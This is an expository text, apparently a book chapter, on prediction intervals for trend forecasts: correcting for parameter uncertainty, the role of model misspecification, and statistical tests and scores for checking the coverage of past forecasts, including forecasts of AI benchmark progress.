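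A computer can do this by drawing one set of parameters from the posterior, simulating one future with those parameters, and repeating both steps several thousand times. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the simulated outcomes are the limits of a 95% interval. The growth rate varies between draws, so the simulated paths spread out more than they would with a single fitted rate. For the random walk with drift, a prior that is flat in $\mu$ and in the logarithm of $K$ gives exactly the same interval as the t distribution.

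A different prior can make the interval narrower or wider, and the data may be little help in choosing one. *Bayesian Long-Run Prediction in Time Series Models*, by Koop, Osiewalski and Steel, shows that priors with almost the same effect on the estimated parameters can lead to very different forecasts. In one case, a prior intended to be uninformative left the one-period-ahead forecast without finite moments.

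The lead time multiplies a difference in priors just as it multiplies an error in the estimated rate. Suppose two forecasters use the same five past changes and each has a prior that counts as one more, but the centres of their priors differ by 0.05 a year. Their estimated rates will differ by only 0.05/6, or about 0.008 a year, but twenty years ahead one central forecast will be 18% higher than the other.

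Bootstrap calibration, which Beran proposed in 1990, needs no prior. It uses simulation to find out how badly the plug-in method performs and then adjusts the limits to compensate. As Tian and colleagues set it out, the forecaster fits the model and then carries out these steps:

1. Simulate a data set of the same length from the fitted model.
2. Refit the model to the simulated data.
3. Simulate the outcome that follows those data, using the parameters from the original fit.
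4. Record the percentile at which this outcome falls in the refitted model's forecast distribution.
5. Repeat many times.

If the plug-in method were accurate, 97.5% of the recorded percentiles would be below 97.5, but when parameter uncertainty matters, a smaller share is. The forecaster finds the value that 97.5% of the recorded percentiles fall below, and uses that percentile of the original fitted distribution as the upper limit. The lower limit works the same way. For a random walk with five past changes and a lead time of five years, the upper limit has to be at about the 99.996th percentile, so the forecaster has to request a 99.99% plug-in interval to get 95% coverage.

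Beran proved that, under regularity conditions, calibration reduces the coverage error from order $1/n$ to order $1/n^2$. This is a large-sample result, so with a handful of observations the error may still be noticeable unless an exact pivot exists, as it does for the random walk. Calibration also takes computing time, because the forecaster has to refit the model to every simulated data set. Cox's alternative was to calculate the leading error term algebraically and shift the nominal level by that amount. This avoids the simulation, but Tian and colleagues note that the necessary formula is usually unavailable.

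None of the three corrections guards against a wrong model. If the real process is a random walk but the forecaster has fitted a line, the bootstrap simulations will contain only lines.

### A test on simulated seasonal series

According to a 2014 Hyndsight post, forecasters almost never used simulation to account for parameter uncertainty because it would take too long. Snyder, Ord and Koehler had already done so in *Prediction Intervals for ARIMA Models* (1997) for a common business forecasting method, and it took less than a minute per series on a Pentium computer.

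The method was additive Holt-Winters, which tracks a series' level, growth rate and seasonal pattern. After each observation it revises each of them by a fraction of the latest forecast error. These fractions are the smoothing parameters, and the forecaster has to estimate them along with the size of the errors. As in the insurance simulation, Snyder and colleagues generated the data from the model itself. They produced ten series for each of 36 combinations of settings for quarterly data and 24 for monthly data.

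For every series, they calculated plug-in intervals and two corrected versions at nominal levels of 90%, 95% and 99%. The Bayesian version drew both the smoothing parameters and the error size from approximate posterior distributions. The other version, a linear approximation that needed less computation, used a formula to add the uncertainty in the smoothing parameters but treated the error size as known. The table shows average coverage as a percentage of the nominal level, so 100 is ideal, and a score of 68 for 95% intervals would mean they contained about 65% of outcomes.

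| Series | Observations | Plug-in | Linear approximation | Bayesian simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly | 16 | 68 | 84 | 89 |
| Quarterly | 36 | 83 | 89 | 91 |
| Quarterly | 72 | 92 | 95 | 95 |
| Monthly | 36 | 76 | 83 | 96 |
| Monthly | 72 | 90 | 93 | 95 |

With four years of quarterly data, the Bayesian correction removed about two thirds of the shortfall. The shortfall was much smaller with eighteen years of data, as the first view predicts. Snyder and colleagues preferred medians to averages because a few very poor intervals pulled the averages down. For the shortest quarterly series, the median score was 72 for the plug-in method and 96 for the Bayesian one.

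Coverage in the quarterly series fell with lead time, from 88 percent one quarter ahead to 78 percent eight quarters ahead for plug-in intervals, and from 97 to 88 percent for Bayesian ones. The Bayesian correction raised coverage at every lead time but did not stop the decline. It did not account for error in the starting level, growth rate and seasonal pattern. Snyder and colleagues estimated these from the first three years and then held them fixed, because they had found that the values made little difference to the results.

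The monthly plug-in intervals did not follow the simple pattern of the random walk. Their average score was 82 one month ahead, 77 from three to six months, and 88 at 24 months. A likely reason for the rise is that some estimated smoothing parameters were too high. In Holt-Winters, higher smoothing parameters make the interval widen faster with lead time, so overestimating them can make a distant plug-in interval too wide. Consistent with this, plug-in intervals most often contained every test outcome in the series whose true smoothing parameters were zero, where any estimation error had to be upward.

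Average coverage can also be near the nominal level when many of the intervals are too wide. In the monthly series with 36 observations, half of the Bayesian intervals contained every outcome in the test, compared with 11% of the plug-in intervals. An interval with a nominal level of 90% or 95% should miss some outcomes, so many of the Bayesian intervals were wider than necessary.

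## The view that a wrong or changing model matters more

In their simulation, Snyder and colleagues always fitted the model that had generated the data. Forecasters working with real series don't know the right model, and Chatfield argues that their intervals would be too narrow on average even if they all corrected for parameter uncertainty. Some of his reasons are technical, such as outliers and non-normal errors. The two that matter most for trend forecasts are that people choose a model using the same data they fit it to, and that the process behind the data may change.

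### Choosing and fitting a model on the same data

Forecasters often try several models and keep the one that fits best. Some of that fit is luck, because the chosen model also matches accidents in the past data that won't recur. Suppose a forecaster tests ten candidate predictors that have no real connection with the outcome, and keeps any that pass a significance test at the 5% level. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A useless predictor passes only if its estimated effect is well away from zero, so any that passes adds a sizeable spurious effect to the model. The usual standard error doesn't allow for this, because it is calculated as if the forecaster had picked the predictor before looking at the data.

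According to Chatfield, forecasters who search a wide class of models are in effect admitting that they don't know which one is right, so it is illogical for them to then forecast as if the model they selected were certainly true.

Makridakis, Hibon and colleagues (1987), in *Confidence intervals. An empirical investigation of the series in the M-competition*, compared forecast intervals with outcomes in the 1,001 series of a large contest between forecasting methods. About as many observations fell outside the intervals as theory predicts in the data used for fitting, but far more did among the later values being forecast. Faraway and Chatfield found something similar when they fitted neural networks to a well-known set of airline data. The standard deviation of the one-step-ahead forecast errors was about twice that of the fitting errors, and the ratio was larger for networks with more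 parameters.

Neither result isolates the effect of model choice. Even a correct model fits the data used to estimate it better than new data, because least squares adjusts the parameters to the scatter in the sample. For a correct straight line fitted to ten yearly points, the typical error in forecasting one year ahead is about 35% larger than the typical error on those ten points. A neural network has many more parameters to adjust, so some of the doubling is probably parameter error.

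A clearer case is David Draper's 1995 analysis of ten econometric models for the price of oil, which Chatfield describes. The models used data up to 1980 to forecast the price in 1990. Their forecasts often differed widely, and none of the ten intervals contained the actual price. Draper estimated that uncertainty about the future given the chosen model made up only about 20% of the total variance. If the full forecast distribution is normal, a single model's 95% interval placed at its centre has a coverage of about 62%. In a random walk with shocks of known size, ignoring the error in the estimated growth rate lowers coverage as much only when the lead time reaches four times the length of the record.

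Draper's remedy was Bayesian model averaging, in which the forecaster weights each model by its prior plausibility and its fit to the data. Each run of the simulation first draws a model according to these weights, then proceeds as it would for a single Bayesian model. The spread of outcomes therefore includes the differences between the models' forecasts, but it can't account for models the forecaster didn't include.

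The most important modelling choice is often whether shocks accumulate or fade. Chatfield fitted one model of each kind to the same series, and both fitted plausibly. The model in which shocks accumulate gave much wider intervals, which were also more realistic in this case. The difference in width was far larger than parameter uncertainty would produce.

Averaging over models doesn't help if the process changes after the forecast. Chatfield thinks no method of computing intervals is likely to succeed when the underlying structure changes suddenly. He recommends using 80% or 90% intervals instead of 95%, to avoid relying on the extreme tails, and telling the reader that the interval assumes the future will be like the past.

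### How much of Hyndman's shortfall could be parameter error

Hyndman found that nominal 95% intervals contained only 71% to 87% of held-out values. This looks like strong support for Chatfield, because the series were real. The underlying paper, *A state space framework for automatic forecasting using exponential smoothing methods* (Hyndman, Koehler and colleagues, 2000), applied a procedure that chooses among many versions of exponential smoothing to series from the M-Competition and the later M3-Competition.

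Parameter error alone can produce a shortfall of this size. In the simulation by Snyder and colleagues, nominal 95% plug-in intervals contained only about 76% of outcomes in quarterly series and 78% in monthly ones, both within Hyndman's range. Using Bayesian simulation to account for parameter uncertainty raised coverage to about 86% and 90%.

The comparison is loose, however, because coverage in the simulation depended heavily on the length of the series. For the longest quarterly series, with 72 observations, coverage was equivalent to about 87% for a 95% interval. If the competition series were mostly that long or longer, parameter error would explain only the smallest shortfalls that Hyndman reported. His range doesn't show which cause was larger.

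### Hindcasts of 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts separate the causes better because they compare real forecast errors with a formula that already includes parameter uncertainty. Farmer and Lafond started with yearly data, mostly costs, for 66 technologies and kept the 53 that had improved by a statistically significant amount over the whole record. They made forecasts from every year that had at least five yearly changes before it, using the latest five changes to forecast every later year in the record. This gave 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead.

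To pool products as different as memory chips and milk, they divided each error by the estimated size of that technology's shocks, squared it, and averaged the results at each lead time. If the shocks are independent, these averages should be proportional to $\tau+\tau^2/m$, as in the random-walk formula. The observed averages grew with lead time in almost this way, but they were about twice as large as the formula predicts, or about 40 instead of 20 five years ahead.

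The 6,391 forecasts are far from independent. Forecasts from neighbouring years share most of their data, and long records supply a disproportionate number of the forecasts. Going by the record lengths that Farmer and Lafond list, US milk alone accounts for 1,270 forecasts, a fifth of the total. To account for this, Farmer and Lafond simulated data sets with the same record lengths and repeated the exercise on each. The real errors were clearly larger than independent shocks would produce. The results were qualitatively the same when they gave every technology equal weight.

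Their explanation was that successive shocks are correlated. In the extended model, each yearly change carries over a fraction $\theta$ of the previous year's shock:

$$y_t-y_{t-1}=\mu+v_t+\theta v_{t-1},$$

where $v_t$ is the new shock in year $t$. If $\theta$ is positive, a year of unusually fast progress tends to follow another, so good and bad years cancel out less. Five neighbouring changes also look more alike than they would if they were independent, and the forecaster underestimates the size of the shocks. For long records and long lead times, correlation multiplies the expected squared error by about $(1+\theta)^2/(1+\theta^2)$, according to Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*

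Farmer and Lafond obtained two different values of $\theta$. They needed a value of 0.63 to make simulated errors as large as the real ones, which multiplies the squared error by about 1.9. When they estimated $\theta$ from the series themselves, leaving out eight with implausibly extreme estimates, the weighted average was 0.25. That multiplies the squared error by only about 1.5, so the correlation they could measure directly accounts for roughly half of the excess squared error.

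Some of that correlation may come from the way people record costs. Many of the values are yearly averages, and averaging a random walk over each year gives successive yearly changes a correlation of about 0.25 even if the underlying shocks are independent. A $\theta$ of 0.25 implies almost the same correlation, 0.24, while a $\theta$ of 0.63 implies 0.45.

The close fit at $\theta = 0.63$ is weaker evidence for correlated shocks than it looks. Farmer and Lafond rightly say that a single value of $\theta$ might have failed to match the errors at all twenty lead times. But the formula with independent shocks already had nearly the right shape, and at medium and long lead times changing $\theta$ mostly moves the whole curve up or down. Farmer and Lafond also tested the full distribution of errors against the model's predictions. They rejected 0.25, with p-values between 0.1% and 1.1%, and did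 not reject 0.63, with p-values between 16% and 21%, but they ran these tests on the same errors they had used to choose 0.63. They also say that they can't tell whether the model is well specified.

The hindcasts show that independent shocks and parameter uncertainty together do not fully explain the errors, but they do not show what else contributed. Occasional very large shocks are unlikely to explain the rest, since Farmer and Lafond found in simulations that these mainly increase errors at short lead times. A growth rate that kept drifting could have made errors grow faster with lead time than they did. Longer windows, of up to 16 yearly changes, also improved the forecasts about as much as they should if growth rates are constant. Older data should have been less useful if growth rates had often changed.

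This is some evidence against the idea that trends in technology costs change too often for past trends to be a guide. But Farmer and Lafond chose the 53 technologies using complete records, which weren't available at the dates of the forecasts. They excluded nuclear electricity, whose cost rose, and crude oil, whose price showed no steady decline. A test that leaves out technologies without a lasting trend will probably understate how often trends fail.

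Lafond and colleagues repeated the exercise for 51 of the technologies with a different model, in which costs fall by a fixed percentage with every doubling of cumulative production. They supplied the actual future production, so the model was used only to predict cost from production. They again included correlated shocks, partly to make the predicted errors as large as the observed ones, but this time they took the value, 0.19, from direct estimates for each technology. In the vast majority of cases, the two models' errors had the same sign and a similar size, because cumulative production mostly grew at a steady exponential rate and was therefore almost interchangeable with time as a predictor. When models extrapolate in nearly the same way, choosing the wrong one does little harm to the forecast.

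### Intervals from past forecast errors

Choosing $\theta$ to match past errors amounts to setting an interval's width by how wrong earlier forecasts were. Forecasters can do this directly, without a formula for the causes of error. Williams and Goodman proposed the method in 1971 and tried it on the number of business telephone lines in service, with results that Chatfield calls promising.

*Empirical prediction intervals revisited* (Lee and Scholtes, 2013) describes the procedure. The forecaster fits a model to a window of old data, forecasts a fixed number of steps ahead, records the error, moves the window forward by one step and repeats. Suppose that 5% of past outcomes were more than 0.4 below the forecast and 5% were more than 0.7 above it. The new 90% interval then runs from 0.4 below the new forecast to 0.7 above it. Scatter, parameter error and a wrong model all contributed to the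 past errors, so the interval allows for all of them. In this example it extends further above the forecast than below it, which corrects for forecasts that tend to be too low.

Lee and Scholtes proved that the coverage approaches the nominal level as data accumulate, whatever forecasting method produced the errors. Their main condition is that the process is stationary and ergodic, which roughly means that its statistical behaviour stays the same over time and that all of it can be learned from a long enough record. A series with a trend doesn't meet this condition until the forecaster converts it to something stable, such as yearly changes.

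The method needs a lot of data. In Lee and Scholtes's tests, intervals for up to ten steps ahead were fairly robust with more than 120 observations. A forecaster with 20 yearly values, a window of six values and a lead time of five years would have only ten past errors, many of them from overlapping periods. The intervals' coverage is also correct only on average across conditions, so they may be too wide in calm periods and too narrow in turbulent ones.

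Conformal prediction is a related method that guarantees a minimum coverage even for small samples, without requiring normal errors or a correct model. In its simplest form, the forecaster ranks $k$ past errors by size, ignoring their signs. The method assumes that the next error is exchangeable with the past ones, meaning that every ordering of the $k+1$ errors is equally probable. The next error is then equally likely to have any rank, so the probability that it is no larger than the $j$-th smallest past error is at least $j/(k+1)$. With ten past errors, an interval that extends the size of the largest error on either side of the forecast has a coverage of at least 10/11, or 91%. A 95% interval needs at least 19 past errors.

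Exchangeability is hard to satisfy for forecasts made over time. Errors from overlapping periods are related, and if growth speeds up, all the errors available at that point come from the slower period. Intervals built from past errors therefore protect against a model that keeps being wrong in the same way, but not against a new change.

### Why the correction is still worth making

People who want intervals to include parameter uncertainty can accept most of Chatfield's argument. They reply that a forecaster can calculate this part of the uncertainty from the model and the data, so leaving it out is an avoidable error. Snyder and colleagues addressed it first because they thought intervals should be reliable when the model is right before anyone tackles the harder problems.

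Farmer and Lafond's result roughly indicates how much difference the correction makes when the model is wrong. The table is for a five-year-ahead forecast based on five yearly changes. In the last column, squared errors are twice as large as the random-walk formula predicts, but their distribution has the same shape.

| Nominal 95% interval | Coverage if the formula is right | Coverage if squared errors are twice as large |
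|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | 76% | 62% |
| With parameter uncertainty | 95% | 88% |

Even with the wrong model, the correction raises coverage by 26 percentage points. Accounting for everything else would add another 7.

The balance between parameter uncertainty and model error is different for a long record, such as the 33 yearly changes behind Farmer and Lafond's solar forecast for 2030. Parameter uncertainty multiplies that forecast's expected squared error by about 1.6, and correlated shocks with a $\theta$ of 0.63 multiply it by a further 1.8. Using the directly estimated $\theta$ instead lowers the probability that modules would be no cheaper than in 2013 from the roughly 5% they gave to about 3%. Chatfield's judgment that the model matters more than the parameters therefore fits the solar forecast better than a forecast from five yearly changes.

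## How to test the coverage of past forecasts

Farmer and Lafond had 6,391 forecasts to compare with outcomes. A set of AI forecasts is usually much smaller, and many of its forecasts concern related benchmarks over the same few years. If few outcomes fall inside the intervals, it is therefore harder to tell whether the method is flawed or the result is bad luck.

### A procedure

The tester should choose the forecasts before looking at the outcomes, because it is tempting to leave out a forecast that failed for some unusual reason. The steps are:

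1. Choose the set by a rule that doesn't depend on the results, such as every 90% interval that a group published in 2023 for an outcome due by the end of 2025.
2. For each forecast, write down the date, the nominal level, the two limits and the resolution rule, which states exactly what counts as the outcome and where to look it up.
3. Mark each outcome as inside, above or below its interval.
4. Count the misses and compare the total with the binomial distribution.

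If 90% intervals are correct and their outcomes are independent, the number of misses in $n$ forecasts follows a binomial distribution with probability 0.1. Twenty forecasts should produce two misses on average. A tester who treats five or more misses as evidence of undercoverage will wrongly reject correct intervals 4.3% of the time.

The tester should also choose the threshold for the number of misses in advance, as US bank regulators do. A bank reports its value-at-risk, the loss it should exceed on only 1% of trading days. This is the limit of a one-sided forecast interval. *Regulatory Evaluation of Value-at-Risk Models* (Lopez, 1999) describes the regulators' rule for 250 days of results. Up to four misses don't change the bank's capital requirement, five to nine raise it, and ten or more raise it by the maximum amount and require the bank to improve its risk management. A bank with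 a perfectly accurate model has about an 11% chance of five or more misses.

### Kupiec's test of the overall share

Kupiec (1995), in *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models*, is the usual reference for testing whether the share of misses is right. His test compares how probable the observed count is under two assumptions: that the true miss rate is the nominal rate $\alpha$, and that it equals the observed share. For $x$ misses in $n$ forecasts, the likelihood ratio statistic is

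$$LR = 2\left[x\ln\frac{x/n}{\alpha} + (n-x)\ln\frac{1-x/n}{1-\alpha}\right].$$

The statistic is zero when the observed share equals $\alpha$ and grows as the share moves further above or below $\alpha$. If the intervals are correct, the statistic follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom in large samples, so a test with a 5% false-alarm rate rejects the intervals when the statistic exceeds 3.84.

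Lopez warns that this cut-off may be wrong in small samples, and it is wrong for 20 forecasts. At a nominal level of 90%, five misses give a statistic of 3.69, just short of rejection. No misses give 4.21, if $0\ln 0$ is taken as zero, so the test rejects a record with no misses even though a correct forecaster has a 12% chance of one. The actual false-alarm rate is 13%, and nearly all of it comes from such records.

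Campbell (2005), in *A Review of Backtesting and Backtesting Procedures*, describes a simpler alternative, which divides the difference between the observed and nominal shares by its standard error. Five misses in 20 give 2.24, above the usual cut-off of 1.96 for a normal distribution, so the two approximations disagree about the same data. With so few forecasts, it is better to calculate the binomial probability exactly, which takes one line in a spreadsheet.

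### How little a small sample reveals

A test with a low false-alarm rate is no use if it fails to detect most bad forecasters. The table gives the probability of detecting 90% intervals whose true coverage is 85% or 75%. In each row, the threshold is the smallest number of misses that keeps the false-alarm rate below 5%.

| Independent forecasts | Reject at | False alarms | Detects true coverage of 85% | Detects true coverage of 75% |
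|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 misses | 1.3% | 5% | 22% |
| 20 | 5 misses | 4.3% | 17% | 59% |
| 40 | 8 misses | 4.2% | 24% | 82% |
| 100 | 16 misses | 4.0% | 43% | 99% |

With ten forecasts, a forecaster whose intervals miss two and a half times as often as they should will usually pass the test. Lowering the threshold to three misses would raise the detection rate to 47%, but it would also raise the false-alarm rate to 7%. Even a hundred forecasts are too few to reliably detect a coverage shortfall of five percentage points.

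A passing result is weak evidence of good coverage. If 17 of 20 outcomes fall inside their forecast intervals, the exact 95% confidence interval for the true coverage runs from 62% to 97%. Reporting this range is more informative than reporting that the forecaster passed.

Coverage tests can miss wrong models even at banks, which have far more data. According to Campbell, Kupiec considered a bank that says its losses will exceed a certain amount on 1% of days, when they actually exceed it on 3%. A test using one year of daily results had only a 65% chance of detecting the error, and a test using two years had about a 90% chance. Lopez simulated sets of 500 daily forecasts from several wrong models. In most cases, the standard tests had less than a 75% chance of rejecting the wrong model, and often less than 50%.

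### When misses come together

All these calculations assume that one miss doesn't make another more likely. Christoffersen (1998), in *Evaluating interval forecasts*, objected that most of the literature tested only the overall share of misses, which can be right even if the misses cluster. He therefore also tested whether the misses were independent.

His independence test puts the forecasts in time order and compares how often a miss follows a miss with how often a miss follows a hit. If the misses are independent, the two rates should be about equal. The likelihood ratio compares a model with separate miss rates for the two situations to a model with a single rate, and the cut-off is again 3.84.

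Suppose 20 forecasts include five misses, all in a row in the middle of the record. Kupiec's statistic is still 3.69, because it doesn't depend on the order of the misses. But the independence statistic is 9.7, because a miss followed four of the five misses and only one of the 14 hits that had a forecast after them.

Conditional coverage is stricter. It requires the probability of a miss to equal the nominal rate whatever the forecaster already knew, including the record of past misses. Christoffersen tests it by adding the two statistics and comparing the sum with a cut-off of 5.99, for two degrees of freedom. In the example, the sum is 13.4. The joint test can detect either fault, but it is somewhat worse at detecting one fault alone than the test for that fault. Campbell simulated a year of daily 5% limits with the right overall share of misses, in which the probability of a miss was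 20% after a miss and 4.2% otherwise. The independence test detected the problem 56% of the time and the joint test 50%.

Christoffersen's test checks only for dependence between neighbouring forecasts, so it can fail to detect dependence between forecasts further apart. Dumitrescu, Hurlin and Madkour (2011), in *Testing interval forecasts*, instead divide the record into blocks and check whether the numbers of misses per block follow a binomial distribution. This can detect dependence between any forecasts in the same block, but it requires enough forecasts to fill several blocks, and the smallest sample in their simulations was 250 forecasts.

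A more basic difficulty for AI forecasts is that independence may be the wrong standard. *Combining Multivariate Density Forecasts Using Predictive Criteria* (2008) states that correct forecasts should give independent results only when they look one step ahead. Five-year forecasts made a year apart share four years of shocks, so their misses will cluster even if every interval is correct. And if a forecaster publishes 16 intervals on the same day for the same year-end, the intervals have no time order to test.

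### How much information correlated forecasts carry

One unexpectedly capable model can set records on many benchmarks in the same month and put all of those outcomes above their intervals. A simple way to allow for this is the design effect, a correction from survey statistics. If every pair of forecasts has the same correlation $\rho$ between their misses, the variance of the observed miss share is

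$$\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{n}\,\bigl[1+(n-1)\rho\bigr].$$

The factor in square brackets is the design effect, and dividing $n$ by it gives the number of independent forecasts that would carry the same information about coverage. For 16 forecasts with a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 5.5, so they are equivalent to about three independent ones. A hundred forecasts with the same correlation are also equivalent to about three, and the number can't exceed $1/\rho$, or 3.3, however many forecasts are added.

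A correlation of 0.3 is not extreme. For correct 90% intervals, it means that if one forecast misses, another also misses with probability 37% instead of 10%.

The binomial threshold is much too strict in this situation. Suppose the miss probability varies between batches of forecasts according to a beta distribution, with an average of 10% and a correlation of 0.3 between misses in the same batch. A forecaster with correct intervals then has a 16% chance of at least five misses in 20, compared with 4% under the binomial model. To keep the false-alarm rate below 5%, the tester would have to raise the threshold to 11 misses. The same forecaster also has a 55% chance of no misses at all, so a perfect record in a single batch provides very little evidence about the intervals' coverage.

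Testers usually can't estimate the correlation from one batch of forecasts, but they can repeat the calculation for several plausible values. They can also group forecasts that the same event could make wrong. Ten intervals for ten coding benchmarks at the end of the same year are closer to one test than to ten. Intervals for different years, or for quantities that depend on different things, add more information.

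*Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (Bosse, Gruson and colleagues, 2022), which evaluates forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths, advises against formal calibration tests in most applied work because forecasts are often correlated. That advice seems right for a single batch of AI forecasts. The binomial calculation, which assumes independence, is still useful as an optimistic limit, because if 20 independent forecasts are too few to tell whether the intervals are well calibrated, 20 correlated ones will be too.

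### What the pattern of misses can show

A 90% interval that leaves out 5% at each end should miss equally often above and below. Misses mostly on one side suggest that the centre was wrong, while misses on both sides suggest that the interval was too narrow.

For example, if the centre of a normal forecast distribution is one standard deviation too low, 26% of outcomes fall above its 90% interval and only 0.4% fall below. If the centre is right but the true standard deviation is 1.47 times the stated one, about 13% fall on each side. Coverage is 74% in both cases, so overall coverage doesn't show which error occurred.

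Having few misses also limits what we can infer from the side they fall on. If misses are independent and equally likely to fall above or below the interval, three misses will all fall on the same side 25% of the time, and six will do so about 3% of the time.

Forecast intervals centred too high or too low may still have missed because the forecaster ignored parameter uncertainty. If a forecaster underestimates the growth rate in one series, every later forecast from that estimate will tend to be too low, and the outcomes that miss the intervals will tend to fall above them. Across many unrelated series, some estimated rates will be too high and others too low, so ignoring parameter uncertainty should produce misses on both sides. Whether outcomes fall above or below the intervals is therefore useful evidence about the cause only when the forecasts come from several separate estimates.

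A low hit rate by itself can't show that the forecaster's mistake was to ignore parameter uncertainty, because a change in the trend or a poorly chosen model would also lower it. If the forecast came from a fitted model, the tester can go back to the data available at the time and recalculate each interval with the correction. Suppose there are 20 separate series, each with a random-walk forecast five years ahead from five yearly changes. The earlier coverage figures for 95% intervals lead to these expected counts:

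| | Misses by plug-in intervals | Misses by corrected intervals |
|---|---|---|
| The random-walk formula is right | 4.8 | 1.0 |
| Squared errors are twice as large as the formula predicts | 7.6 | 2.4 |

The drop in misses from the first column to the second is the number that the correction would have prevented. Parameter error didn't necessarily cause all of those misses, since a wider interval also catches outcomes that strayed for other reasons. If the corrected intervals reach their nominal coverage, parameter uncertainty is enough to explain the original shortfall, but if they still miss too often, something else contributed.

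Twenty series would often be too few to detect undercoverage. A test that rejects the intervals after four or more misses has a false-alarm rate of 1.6%. If the formula is right, this test has a 74% chance of detecting the plug-in intervals' undercoverage. If squared errors are twice as large as the formula predicts, it has only a 21% chance of detecting the corrected intervals' undercoverage. Farmer and Lafond compare the size of the errors with the formula, which makes better use of the data because it takes into account how far each outcome was from the forecast.

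Judgmental forecasts don't allow this calculation, because they have no fitted parameters. If a panel's 90% intervals contain only 70% of outcomes, the panel may have given too little thought to uncertainty in the growth rate, but the coverage alone isn't enough to tell whether that was the cause.

### Testing the whole forecast distribution

Diebold, Gunther and Tay (1997), in *Evaluating Density Forecasts*, point out that a test of 90% intervals does not show whether intervals at other levels have the right coverage. If the forecaster has given a full probability distribution, the tester can use all of it through the probability integral transform, which is the probability that the forecast gave to outcomes at or below the one that occurred. The value is 0.5 for an outcome at the forecast's median and 0.95 for one at its 95th percentile.

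If the forecast distributions are correct, a tenth of these values should fall between 0 and 0.1, a tenth between 0.1 and 0.2, and so on, which makes their histogram flat. For one-step-ahead forecasts, Diebold and colleagues proved that the values should also be independent. Departures from flatness help to identify the fault:

- a U shape means that too many outcomes fell in the tails, so the distributions were too narrow;
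- a hump in the middle means that they were too wide;
- a slope from one side to the other means that the forecasts were too high or too low.

Diebold and colleagues prefer looking at the histogram to running a single overall test, because a rejection doesn't show what went wrong. But Bosse and colleagues cite examples of clearly miscalibrated forecasters whose histograms are flat because errors in different situations cancel out.

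AI forecasters often publish only a few percentiles. The tester can then count the outcomes between them and apply Pearson's chi-squared test, which Campbell recommends for testing several levels at once. The statistic is the sum, over all the ranges, of (observed count − expected count)² / expected count. Suppose a forecaster gives the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of 20 independent quantities:

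| Where the outcome fell | Expected | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Below the 10th percentile | 2 | 1 |
| 10th percentile to median | 8 | 4 |
| Median to 90th percentile | 8 | 9 |
| Above the 90th percentile | 2 | 6 |

The 80% intervals missed seven times. A correct forecaster would do at least that badly 9% of the time, so this isn't enough to reject them by the usual standard. Pearson's statistic also reflects the direction of the misses, six of which were high, and its value of 10.6 is well above the cut-off of 7.8. But expected counts of two are too small for the chi-squared approximation to be accurate, so the tester should calculate the probability exactly or by simulation. *Chi-squared tests of interval and density forecasts* gives exact methods and applies the tests to the Bank of England's inflation forecasts. Those forecasts widened too quickly with lead time, which is the opposite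 of the fault in a plug-in interval.

The extra information helps to a limited extent. In one of Campbell's simulations of a year of trading, Pearson's test identified a bad risk model 33% of the time, compared with 26% for Kupiec's test. Lopez reports that another test of the full distribution becomes unreliable with fewer than 500 observations.

### The interval score

Coverage is easy to game. A forecaster who gives a range of 0% to 100% for every benchmark score will never miss. Someone who wants coverage of exactly 90% could give that range for nine questions out of ten and an absurdly narrow one for the tenth. The interval score prevents this by charging for width as well as for misses. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, write it for an interval from $l$ to $u$ and an outcome $y$ as

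$$(u-l)+\frac{2}{\alpha}\times\text{the distance by which } y \text{ falls outside the interval},$$

where $\alpha$ is the nominal miss rate and lower scores are better. For a 90% interval, each unit of distance outside costs as much as 20 units of width. If the forecast range for a benchmark is 60% to 80% and the result is 83%, the score is 20 + 20 × 3, or 80. The range of 0% to 100% scores 100 whatever happens. At a result of 90%, the narrower range would score 220 and do worse.

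The factor $2/\alpha$ makes the score proper, which means that forecasters can expect to do best by reporting what they believe (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005, *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*). If outcomes have a standard normal distribution, the correct 90% interval of ±1.645 has an expected score of 4.1. An interval of ±1 scores 5.3 because it misses too often, and one of ±3 scores 6.0 because it is too wide.

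The score can also show whether correcting for parameter uncertainty is worth the extra width. For example, a forecaster might fit a random walk to five yearly changes and give 95% intervals for five years ahead. If the model is right, the correction raises the average width from 8.2 to 16.5 times the size of a typical yearly shock, but lowers the average penalty for misses from 16.1 to 3.0 in the same units. The expected score is the sum of the two, so it improves from 24.3 to 19.5.

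The penalty has separate parts for misses above and below the interval, so the average score also shows which kind of error added the most to it. Bracher and colleagues recommend looking at each lead time separately, since long-range forecasts tend to have larger and more variable scores that dominate an overall average. For a quantity that grows exponentially, it makes sense to calculate the score on the logarithmic scale, because otherwise the last few outcomes will outweigh all the earlier ones.

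The score compares forecasters on the same questions, but it has no fixed value that separates good intervals from bad ones. Different users may also reasonably want different scores. Diebold and colleagues proved that no single score can rank two imperfect forecast distributions as every possible user would.

### Traps in AI data

Many benchmark scores can't exceed 100%. If a fitted trend gives a 90% interval of 88% to 104%, no outcome can fall above it, so a correct method should miss only about 5% of the time instead of 10%. Including many such intervals will make a method's coverage look better than it is. The tester can exclude them using a rule chosen in advance, or test only their lower limits, since 5% of outcomes should fall below those.

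The resolution rule has to state which version of a benchmark counts, how many attempts the AI system gets, and which tools it may use, because these can greatly affect the score. If the rule is unclear, the tester should resolve the forecast both ways and report the total number of misses for each. In a set of 20 forecasts, one disputed outcome can change the count from four misses to five and reverse the test's result.

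Some benchmarks are discontinued before the forecast date. This may be because AI systems have solved them, in which case the missing outcomes are more likely to be ones that forecasters underestimated, and dropping them would make coverage look too high. Suppose three of 20 outcomes are missing and three of the other 17 fall outside their forecast intervals. Coverage over all 20 could be anywhere from 70% to 85%, depending on how many of the missing outcomes would have fallen inside their intervals.

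Forecasts of dates have a related problem, because early arrivals resolve first. Suppose that a forecaster in 2022 gave a 90% interval of 2024 to 2035 for some milestone. If the milestone had arrived in 2023, a tester could have counted the miss at once, but a late miss can't be counted until 2036. A 2026 test of such forecasts that includes only resolved questions can therefore contain early misses but no late ones.

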